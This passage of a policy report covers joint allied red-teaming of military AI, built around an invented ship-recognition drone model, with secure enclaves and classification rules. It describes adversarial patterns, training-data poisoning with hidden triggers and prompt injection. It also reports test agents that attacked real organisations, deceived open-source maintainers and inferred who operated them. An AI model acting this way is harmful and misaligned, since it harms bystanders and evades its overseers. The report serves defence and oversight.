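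Companies face further checks. NATO's rules on contracts require clearances for a contractor's premises and staff, and control international visits. A British company also needs government approval before it sends anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or higher to a foreign recipient, according to the UK Government's *Form 680 policy and guidance*. An engineer who discovered a dangerous flaw would therefore need approval before sending details with such a marking to a counterpart abroad.

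### How state C misses a flaw

Suppose the invented test produces two serious findings. The first is that the model labels B's wooden fishing boats as patrol craft in rough water. B's testers found this with B's own photographs, and both A and B are happy for C to know. The second is that a pattern of painted stripes makes the model call a supply ship a ferry. The red team copied the stripes from A's intelligence about how the enemy has been painting its ships, and A shares that intelligence with B but not with C.

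A combined report can go only to states that may see everything in it:

{A, B, C} ∩ {A, B} = {A, B}

A report on the fishing boats alone could have gone to all three. If the team adds a third finding, based on a file that C's navy shares only with A, only A can read the whole report. The problem grows with the number of findings. Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 90% chance of being allowed to see each finding, independently of the others. Its chance of being allowed to read all of a report with 20 findings is then 0.9^20, or about 12%.

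A's officials therefore prepare a version for C. They remove the stripes, then the total number of findings and the overall error rate, because C might infer from either figure that something is missing. C receives a clear account of a problem with fishing boats. Its drone crews start to double-check patrol craft but still trust the label "ferry", since the report gives them no reason to doubt it. They might have been more careful without the report.

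Weeks later, one of C's drones films a striped supply ship and the model labels it a ferry, so C's crew lets it pass. The label, without the picture, also goes into a shared map that A's ships use. A's captains know about the stripes but have no reason to suspect this ferry. A's secrecy has made its own forces less safe, even though everyone followed the rules.

The American order has an emergency provision that allows an agency head, when lives are in imminent danger, to authorise disclosure to people who would not otherwise qualify. The agency head must reveal as little as possible and promptly tell the originator. A similar rule in A might help on the day of an attack, but it would be less useful for a flaw that could cause harm at any time in the next three years.

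### Evidence on over-classification and delay

Officials have long accepted that they classify too much. The US Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, which also notes that WikiLeaks had published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. Leaks on that scale push officials to withhold more, because an official may get into serious trouble for releasing too much but is unlikely to be blamed for a warning that an ally never received.

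Figures on release to allies are scarce. Aftergood (2017), in *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments*, reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency had made three requests for exceptions to the disclosure policy. This shows that agencies do use the procedure, but the count excludes cases in which officials decided a request was not worth making.

AUKUS ought to be a favourable case, since its three members already share intelligence. One of the eight working groups in its technology arm deals with information-sharing, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*. Yet in March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee that regulatory barriers were hindering the partnership. Salem (2026) reported in *State Dept* that he called them a "fishing knot" that would take both new regulations and new laws to undo. The following month,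 the House of Commons Defence Committee said the technology arm had made a disappointing start. The committee also wanted the governments to remove barriers to moving staff between the three countries and consider a special AUKUS visa, Maggiani reported.

Releasing secret test information to a wider group would probably be even harder. The witnesses Kaushal and Gaston told the British Parliament in 2025 that Britain should not yet press for Japan or South Korea to join AUKUS. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS/ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025), Kaushal pointed to unresolved differences in how prospective partners, particularly Japan, control information. This weakens the case for inviting Japanese testers, even if they know western Pacific shipping well.

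Sir Stephen Lovegrove completed a classified review of AUKUS for the British government at the end of 2024, and the American and Australian governments received a version. In May 2026 there was still no public version. A minister, Dan Jarvis, explained that the government wanted to protect what American, Australian and other contributors had said in confidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). The review is a policy document, so the delay did not leave anyone using faulty equipment.

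There is fairly good evidence that allied work is slow, but much weaker evidence of how much of the delay comes from over-classification, because the problem DiNanno describes includes export control as well as secrecy, and visas have little to do with either. A joint red team could easily measure its own delays in sharing findings by recording the date of each finding and the date each state received it. Stanley-Lockman suggests using existing test agreements in a similar way, to learn how willing and able allies are to exchange the data that AI testing needs.

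### Agreeing a classification guide before the test

The most useful remedy is probably a joint classification guide, which lists the kinds of information a test may produce and gives each a classification level and a set of permitted readers. The United States already requires its agencies to write such guides for their own secrets, and a senior official must personally approve each one. The project security instructions that NATO uses for joint programmes could serve as a model. British defence contractors receive a similar document, called a security aspects letter, which lists the secret parts of a contract. The UK Ministry of Defence updated its *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* on these letters in 2026.

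A guide for the ship-recognition case might begin like this. All the entries are invented.

| Information | Level | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The share of attacks that succeed | RESTRICTED | A, B, C |
| What drone crews should do about a flaw | RESTRICTED | A, B, C |
| Conditions in which the model fails, such as low sun | SECRET | A, B, C |
| The exact stripes that fool it | SECRET | A, B |
| Where A's intelligence came from | TOP SECRET | A |

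Under this guide, C's crews would be told to check every ferry by eye, but not why. A would have agreed to this before the test, when it had no particular failure to be embarrassed about. Because the warning is vague, it creates some extra work for C. Suppose C's drones label 300 ships a week as ferries, and ten of them have stripes. A crew that knew about the stripes would check ten ships, but a crew with only the warning would check all 300 and might give up after a month.

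The guide would take time to negotiate, and nobody can list in advance every flaw that a red team will find. For flaws it doesn't list, the guide could name one official in each state who must answer within, say, five days. The three states shouldn't treat silence as consent, because originators would then refuse to join. Cautious negotiators might give every entry the highest classification level that anyone proposed, which would make the guide worse than deciding case by case. *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* (Bogdanov, 2023) found that military allies still needed common standards for classifying the threat intelligence they exchange, so the three states may have little to copy from.

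### Other remedies

Testers can write for release from the start by limiting the main report to what all three states may read and moving the rest to a secret annex. The American order already encourages this when only a small part of a document is secret. The split takes little effort, but it makes the report less useful to engineers, who need the flaw, the evidence and the exact input side by side. Someone also has to keep the two parts consistent each time the team repeats a test.

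Another option is to use unclassified stand-in data. A could give C's testers public photographs of supply ships, tell them nothing about the stripes, and ask them to fool the model with paint. If they discovered the stripes independently, the finding would no longer depend on A's intelligence. It would still be secret, as a weakness in A's model, but A could discuss it with C without exposing the source. The attempt may well fail, since with the invented 40% chance that a given team finds a given flaw, C would miss it more often than not. A's officials would also have to avoid dropping hints, which would pass on the intelligence they were trying to protect.

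A could instead clear a few named people from C for this one project. Two of C's engineers might read the full report in A's laboratory and then adjust the settings on C's drones so that the model stopped giving striped ships a confident label. C's fleet would be safer within days. But the engineers could not tell their commander why they had made the change, and he might refuse to accept software changes without an explanation. C would also depend on two people, either of whom could fall ill or change jobs.

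Some calculations avoid disclosure altogether. Bogdanov recommends secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose that A has found 12 flaws, B 30 and C 5, and that they want only the total. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
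|---|---|---|---|
| A's 12 | 20 | −15 | 7 |
| B's 30 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| C's 5 | −4 | 25 | −16 |
| Total | 25 | 21 | 1 |

They then announce only the bottom row, which adds up to 47. (A real system would use much larger random numbers.) C learns that its allies have counted 42 flaws between them, some of which may be duplicates or already known to C. That gives C a good reason to ask questions, though it can't tell from the total what any of the flaws are.

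Related methods could let C run its secret photographs through A's model without C revealing the photographs or A revealing the weights. They take far more computing than an ordinary run. Bogdanov has an interest in the technology's success because he works for Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops it, but he acknowledged in 2023 that none of the big American cloud services offered a version that worked at scale across several clouds. Running the photographs this way would show C only the failures that its own photographs triggered, so unless they included a striped ship, its crews would still trust the label "ferry".

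## Choosing where the test runs and keeping it contained

Testing the ship-recognition model against C's secret photographs requires loading both onto the same computer, and whoever runs that computer may be able to copy them. The choice of computer therefore decides which state takes the bigger risk. The allies also have to keep the test from affecting anyone outside it. In 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked real organisations during tests that should have involved only practice targets.

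### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What moves | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Each state tests its own copy | The model's weights | The owner trusts every partner to guard the weights for good |
| Visitors test at the owner's site | People, and the test material they bring | Partners trust the owner not to record what they try; the owner trusts them to take nothing home |
| The partner sends its tests to the model | Images or questions, and often the program that scores the answers | The partner trusts the owner not to keep the tests or train on them |
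| Both go into a shared protected computer | The model and the tests, both encrypted | Both trust the chip's maker, the computer's operator and the software |

Separate copies give testers the most freedom, and the owner gives up nothing by allowing them if the weights are already public. AISI reports that it and CAISI have jointly evaluated one such open-weight model, Kimi K3.

Sending the tests to the model is usually easiest, but the model's owner may then train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 language models. In the invented case, B might send A 500 pictures of wooden fishing boats, which the contractor mistakenly adds to its training data. At the next test, the model would get nearly all 500 right but still misread other wooden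 boats, so the three states would wrongly think they had fixed the flaw.

A's laboratory seems the best place for most of the work on the ship-recognition model. The access agreement already names it, and the contractor's engineers are nearby if something breaks. B and C already have the model in their drones, so giving them separate copies would add less risk than it would for a frontier model. But if A has sealed the drones' computers, an unprotected copy in an office would still be much easier to steal than one in a drone.

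C's photographs are the exception, because C doesn't want A to see them. They could go into a shared protected computer with the model. If C distrusts that technology, an engineer from A could carry the model to C's naval base on a locked computer, wait while C's staff tested it on the photographs, and then take it home. This would be slow and awkward, but both sides would understand what they were trusting.

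### Test networks and guarded links

Visits become expensive when a test lasts for months. A coalition test network lets people in several states work on the same system from their own sites. It is separate from operational military networks, and everyone on it may see everything on it. CCDCOE runs a simple version for Locked Shields, with nothing very secret on it. A network for the ship-recognition case would also need encrypted lines between the three states, approved rooms at each end and one agreed classification level. It could hold the model and the findings that all three may read, but not C's photographs.

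Testers will still need to move files between this network and others. A guarded link between two networks of different classification inspects each file and passes only those that match agreed rules. The simplest kind carries traffic one way, for instance through an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. This suits moving public photographs up to a secret network. Moving results down to a less classified network is harder, because a file could contain something secret that its sender didn't notice.

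A strict file format limits how much data can leak. Suppose the guard lets out one file a day, which lists 10,000 image numbers in a fixed order and one of 16 ship types for each. Each choice of type takes 4 bits, so the labels can carry at most 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. A spy hiding 100 megabytes of model weights in the labels would need 20,000 files, or about 55 years. The guard gives much less protection to the list of flaws. "Fails in low sun" easily fits in one file, and a machine that checks formats can't recognise that a pattern in the labels has become secret, so someone with the right clearance still has to review what leaves.

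### How a secure enclave works

On an ordinary rented computer, the operator can read the test questions, the answers and the model's weights while the model runs, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. So can another person with enough control over the machine. A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding it from the operator. Trask and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows, here with A's model and C's photographs:

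1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it.
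4. A and C each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use.
5. If everything matches, A sends in the model and C its photographs, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the test, gives the agreed results to the agreed readers and shuts down.

The fingerprint is useful only if both states know what the software does. Ideally they can read its source code, build it themselves and get the same fingerprint. But A may want to hide how its model works, and C may want to hide how it scores the answers. The proposed solution would let each side black out parts of its program if the enclave can confirm that those parts use only approved operations, such as addition and multiplication, none of which can send data out.

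Users of an enclave must still trust its operator and the chip's manufacturer not to collude, because the two together could break its secrecy, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. That trust is harder to justify between states. In the 2026 pilot, the processor came from Intel, the graphics chip from NVIDIA and the cloud service from Google, all American companies. If the United States were the owner state, a partner would have to consider whether Washington could order them to cooperate.

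*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the secrets. Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves before. For C's photographs, preventing a leak probably matters more than preventing a false result, so C should pick one machine and inspect it thoroughly.

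### What the pilots showed

The first pilot with a government tester used no secret material. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic. A small old model, GPT-2, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing the test and approving it. The process would take far longer if three governments had to consult their lawyers.

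A 2026 test used an enclave to hold two organisations' real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, and AVERI, an institute that audits AI, tested it on prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either.

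That is real progress, and it involved a government institute testing a foreign company's model. The claim still requires more trust in Google than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. Its engineers could not replace all of the model's proprietary code in time, so some of it was not inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this. AVERI may reasonably have decided that Google wouldn't cheat to see a set of prompts, but a navy with informants to protect would need stronger assurance.

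Speed is a smaller problem than it was. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, in an enclave without a graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, against 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from the missing graphics chip. With newer chips that have built-in enclaves, the slowdown can be under 5%, according to NVIDIA figures cited by Trask and colleagues. Model size is still a limit, because the 2026 pilot used a single graphics chip and the biggest models need many.

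Another difficulty is that compression may add flaws to a model or remove existing ones. On a standard set of knowledge questions, the compressed Llama got 51.4% right and the full version 58.9%, though differences in set-up explain some of the gap. The ship-recognition model has to run on a drone, so it is probably small enough to fit into one enclave without compression.

The testers in these pilots sent in prepared questions, which isn't really red-teaming, because an attacker looks at each failure and decides what to try next. B could put its attack program inside the enclave and let it adapt there, but A would then have to agree to what comes out, because a deck pattern that fools the model reveals something about the model. For now an enclave looks most useful for jobs like C's, with a fixed set of secret photographs and a short list of results. NIST, the US standards agency, is also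 working with OpenMined and expects the project to inform voluntary standards.

### Testing with secret expertise

Sometimes the secret is an expert's knowledge, and no computer can hide it from the people who need it to build a defence. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, faced this problem in its work with Anthropic. Its specialists know which questions would help someone build a bomb, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations.

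The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believes this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Testing the model there presumably let the specialists ask it classified questions without showing them to Anthropic. After a year, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

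Anthropic says the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and wrote artificial test prompts, starting from the agency's examples. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. They then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. This process worked without Anthropic needing to learn why each warning sign mattered or the NNSA needing to read real users' conversations.

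In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures reveal something about the test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962

so *h* is about 73%. Out of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless prompts in the long run, it would have a reasonable chance (about 5%) of flagging none of those 80.

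A small error rate matters because real users rarely ask how to build a bomb. Suppose 10 in 100,000 nuclear conversations are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch nine or ten harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic saw false alarms when it applied the classifier to a share of real conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A further step that summarises flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

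C could use the same method in the ship-recognition case. Its navy could write an unclassified list of common features of disguised supply ships, such as a false funnel or containers stacked in front of the bridge. A's contractor would make artificial pictures from the list, run them through the model and let C's experts check the labels. C would have to word the list carefully, because a list that was too precise would reveal what C's navy had seen. Artificial ships may also be easier to recognise than real ones in bad weather, so a good result would not prove that the model can recognise real ships.

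The nuclear project also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the US government. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that by March 2026 President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with the company. An ally that relied on the classifier could have lost it because of a dispute it had no part in.

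### Test agents that attacked real organisations

An AI agent with internet access can attack bystanders during a test, whereas the ship-recognition model can only label pictures. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Its staff had been running a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

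In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. The agents' activity also affected other users of GitHub, which hosts the project, and broke its terms of service. AISI found no evidence of lasting damage, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, which is not a rate to expect elsewhere because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort in one unusual test.

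No agent broke out of AISI's protected environment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests, to see what the models could do at their most capable. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. Making the environment harder to break out of would not have helped, because the agents used the internet access they had been given.

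Developers had similar trouble in the same months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Three capable organisations had lost control of test agents within a few months, so allies should plan for it to happen to them.

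AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, as well as checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. On 1 October AISI described further security changes and said that work remained. Testers can also simulate the outside world, as AISI did in September with GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked software suppliers without being asked, more often than earlier OpenAI models had, but the suppliers were invented. A convincing simulation takes time to build, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in one.

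Containment also covers what an agent learns. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in a protected environment worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's research timetable. An agent in a secret joint test could similarly work out which states were taking part and record this in a log that one of them later released.

Even the ship-recognition test could involve such an agent. B's team might use a frontier model to search for deck patterns, and that model might try to get the answer faster by accessing the contractor's email server. The control team should therefore apply the same limits to the testers' AI tools as to the system under test.

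### Who can stop the test

The unwanted activity began on Saturday 25 July, and the alert came on Tuesday morning. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. It probably helped that AISI was running the test itself and didn't have to contact anyone in another capital. A joint test with staff in three time zones would have more people to watch it at odd hours, but this would help only if each of them had authority to act.

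Suppose three states run a test, and each state's duty officer independently has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes. If all three must agree to stop the test, the chance of stopping it in that time is 0.9³, or about 73%. If any one of them can stop it, the chance is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. Any state should therefore be able to stop a test alone, but restarting it should require all three. The state whose model is being tested might then stop the test whenever the model looked bad. The agreement can discourage this by requiring a written reason within a day and letting all three states keep the results so far.

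In the enclave design that Trask and colleagues describe, the host's only special power is to turn the enclave off, which the other party cannot do. The three states could instead write software that stops unless each of them sends it a fresh signal every minute. An enclave that hides the test from the operator also hides it from the control team. This does no harm for C's photographs, but an agent that can attack networks needs a monitor, approved by all the states, inside the enclave, and it must have no route to the internet.

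Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt automatically if a model tampered with its own software, because the fingerprint would no longer match. This safeguard would not have stopped the agents in AISI's test, which used the access they had. Stopping the machine also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. One of AISI's agents left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained.

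### Who warns a third state, and who pays

A runaway test may harm a country whose government doesn't know about the test. Suppose B's testers run an agent in A's laboratory, and it breaks into a port's computers in state D. A may expect B to warn D because B set the task, while B may expect A to do it because the attack came from A's network. Both may hope that the developer will. D's officials see an attack from a government IP address in A and may think it is deliberate. If D is a rival, they could retaliate before anyone explains what happened.

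The simplest rule is that the state whose network the agent left should warn D, whoever caused the problem. That state has the connection records, and D will trace the attack to its network anyway. It should send the warning within hours and include which systems the agent reached, when it stopped and whom to call. A, B and C should agree on a release marking for this message before the test. Otherwise, originator control could delay it while C decides whether D may learn that the test exists. They can leave out the model's name and the purpose of the test, which D doesn't need to clean its computers.

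Liability is harder to settle afterwards because the parties can easily dispute who was responsible. In AISI's incident, one organisation had written the task and opened the internet connection, while two American companies had built the models. A developer that hands over a model with its safeguards off will probably demand a contract that makes the testers bear the risk. The victim's own courts may not allow it to sue a foreign government.

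NATO's Status of Forces Agreement of 1951 provides a partial precedent. When visiting troops on duty damage someone's property, the host state handles the claim. If one visiting state alone was responsible, it pays 75% and the host pays 25%. On that split, if B's agent did $1 million of damage from A's laboratory, B would pay $750,000 and A $250,000. The NATO rule covers damage in the host state, so A, B and C would have to extend it to victims elsewhere, such as the port in D. They would also have to promise to keep the test's logs and let an agreed investigator read them, because otherwise nobody could show whether B's instructions or A's open connection had caused the damage.

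## Running the attack on military and general-purpose models

Once the partners have access to a model, a place to test it and permission to read one another's findings, they have to agree on the attack. Without a written plan, three governments will probably argue afterwards about whether a failure matters, because each will have had a different failure in mind. The table sets out a plan for the ship-recognition case, and all its entries are invented.

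| Step | Ship-recognition case |
|---|---|
| Mission and harm | The drones look for enemy supply ships in one strait. The harm is a supply ship that the model labels a ferry for ten seconds or more, long enough for a crew to move on |
| Assumed adversary | A navy that can paint its ships, jam satellite navigation and put false pictures online, and that may have recovered one crashed drone |
| Attack classes | Deceived cameras, corrupted training pictures, behaviour hidden in the model, and crews who trust the labels too much or too little |
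| Rules | Testers may repaint the partners' own ships and attack a copy of the training system. They may not touch the contractor's real network or jam signals outside the range |
| Stopping point | Testers drop an attack after 60 failures in a row. Flying ends after 80 passes over a ship or six weeks |
| Success measure | How much more often the model mislabels a disguised supply ship than an undisguised one in the same weather |

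The best public model for such a plan comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which asked companies in March 2025 to help it build a red team for battlefield AI. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) sets out the terms.

### The harm and the adversary

DARPA judges an attack by its effect on the mission. In SABER's first exercise, the red team is to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it is to reduce the share of missions that small helicopter drones complete. The effect on the mission is a better measure than the model's accuracy because some mistakes don't change the outcome. For example, if the ship-recognition model called a frigate a destroyer, the crew would still follow the ship.

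Allies may care about different harms. B would worry most about its fishermen, whose wooden boats the model mistakes for patrol craft in rough water, and C would worry most about supply ships the model fails to flag. The plan should include a separate score for each type of error, because an average could improve while one of them got worse.

The assumed adversary determines how much the testers may know. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, according to DARPA's *SABER*. But they have mostly worked in controlled conditions, often with access to the model's weights and full control of every image. On a battlefield, a printed pattern has to fool the model through a moving camera, at odd angles, and in glare and bad weather. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper limit on what an enemy could do, and says nobody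 knows how close a real attack would come to that limit.

DARPA plans to give its red team no passwords, weights or ready-made access. It adds in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will vary how much the team knows, from a full view of the model's workings to very little, and compare the results. A joint test could do the same at little cost. B's testers could use the weights in A's laboratory to design a deck pattern, while C's testers designed one using only queries. If both patterns worked equally well over a real ship, A would learn that restricting access to the weights had not protected it from this attack.

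### Five classes of attack

The simplest attacks deceive the sensors. An attacker can change the scene, for instance with paint, or corrupt what the sensor receives, with a laser or a false navigation signal. Adding sensors makes this harder. DARPA expects its ground vehicle to carry up to five kinds, including radar and a thermal camera, and has told bidders they will have to consider several at once. Suppose the ship drones also carry a thermal camera, striped paint fools the ordinary camera on 35% of passes, and a false heat source fools the thermal one on 20%. If the two failures are independent and the drone needs only one correct view, the enemy gets past on 0.35 × 0.20, or 7%, of passes. Fog might blind both cameras at once, so the testers should measure the combined rate instead of multiplying the separate ones.

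Corrupting the training data takes longer but can affect every drone. DARPA gives the example of an intruder who gets into the retraining data and makes a vehicle's model fail in one environment while it still does well on the test range. The attack may need little false data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A model that identifies ships learns from pictures, so the figure may not apply to it. The risk rises when allies pool their data. If A's contractor trains on photographs from all three states, an enemy can target whichever state guards its photographs worst.

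Some hidden behaviours stay dormant until a particular signal appears in the model's input. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse in general and should show up in ordinary monitoring, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One of their examples is a military system that won't engage targets carrying a certain visual marker. Testers are unlikely to find such a marker by trying patterns at random. If the signal is one of a million possible patterns and they try 10,000, they have a 1% chance of finding it.

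Partner states have their own reason to look for hidden behaviour, since the owner state could have planted it. B might wonder whether A's model would track A's own warships if the two countries fell out. To check properly, B would want the weights and the training data, which are what A least wants to show. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models under government direction. Allies could adapt the idea by having B plant a behaviour in a spare copy of the ship model and C try to find it without being told what it is. If C fails, a clean report from C on the real model would be weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

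Language models that act as agents are vulnerable to smuggled instructions, because an agent that reads emails or web pages can follow text in them as if it came from its user. The ship-recognition model is safe from this because it only returns labels. But suppose A's headquarters also uses an agent to combine the labels with public port notices in a daily summary for commanders. An enemy could hide an instruction in a port notice, and the agent might leave a ship out of the summary. SABER would miss this problem because DARPA has limited it to models that recognise or classify things and ruled out language models.

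The last class of attack targets the people who use the model. In an earlier DARPA programme on air combat, test pilots who could override the AI often did so too soon because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. An enemy could encourage crews to trust a model too little or too much. For example, it might sail harmless ferries that look like supply ships until the crews stopped believing the alarms, and only then send the supply ships. To test for this, the control team could show the same film to two groups of drone crews, one with the model's labels and one without, and count how many supply ships each group missed. State B's crews would add something that A, the model's owner, can't easily hire, because they have had different training and may trust the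 labels more or less than A's crews do.

A capable enemy would combine these methods. DARPA quotes Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, as saying that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to do real harm on the battlefield. In the ship case, an enemy might take the weights from a crashed drone, use them to design a pattern and paint it on a hull. If the three steps had a 50%, 60% and 35% chance of working, the whole attack would succeed about 10% of the time. The step most likely to fail is the best place for A to spend money on defence, and a team that tests each step separately would not know which step that was.

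### Rules, stopping and scoring

SABER lets the red team use ordinary hacking or jamming to reach the AI, for example to steal its weights or alter what its sensors report, as long as the damage comes through the AI. Taking over a vehicle's steering directly is out of scope. This rule is a useful compromise in the dispute over whether to attack the model alone or the whole system, because it keeps the test on AI while allowing for attacks that don't come through the camera. For the ship drones, it would allow B to break into the update server and change the model, but not to cut the radio link, so A would still need someone to test the radio.

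DARPA also plans no back-and-forth between its red team and the people who run the system under attack. That seems right for a joint test too and fits the access agreement in the ship-recognition case, under which A keeps the model frozen. The rules also apply to the testers' own AI tools because of what agents did in AISI's July test.

Testers need to decide in advance when to give up, or they will stop as soon as they get a result they like. The invented plan uses 60 failures because an attack that worked 5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of failing 60 times in a row. After 60 straight failures, testers can be fairly confident that the attack's true success rate is below 5%. This applies only to that attack in those conditions, and someone may later think of a better pattern. The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which 60 pictures taken on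 one calm afternoon would not be.

Running a fixed number of tests wastes effort when the result is already clear. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues a language-model test where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. A joint team could use a similar rule to divide scarce flying time, provided all the states agreed on it before the first flight.

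The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the defined failure, needs to be compared with how often the model makes the same mistake when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the drones make 40 passes over an undisguised supply ship and 40 over a painted one, and the model misidentifies the ship as a ferry on 2 of the undisguised passes and 14 of the painted ones. The attack success rate is 35%, but 5% of passes would have failed without the paint, so the paint accounts for about 30 percentage points. With so few passes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 46 points. That is precise enough to show that the paint works, but not to rank two patterns that score 30 and 35.

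DARPA wants to take time and money into account as well. Its formula for the effectiveness of a red team is

ARTE = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower *P* means more damage. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one, and the three *θ*s are the weights on *P*, *T* and *C*. DARPA expects the score to rise to 10%, then 20%, then 40% above its starting value over the nine months of each exercise.

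The formula sensibly favours attacks that are practical for a real enemy, but the score can rise even when an attack fools the model no more often. In the ship case, the model gets 95% of passes right without the paint and 65% with it, so *P* is about 0.68. If *P* has a weight of one half, time (*T*) and cost (*C*) have a quarter each, and both start at 0.6, the score is about 1.56. If the testers then cut *T* and *C* to 0.23 each, the score rises to about 2.2, which exceeds the target of a 40% increase although *P* has not changed. Allies should therefore report the three parts separately. They also might not agree on the weights, since a state that faces a rich enemy would care less about cost.

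### The AUKUS trials

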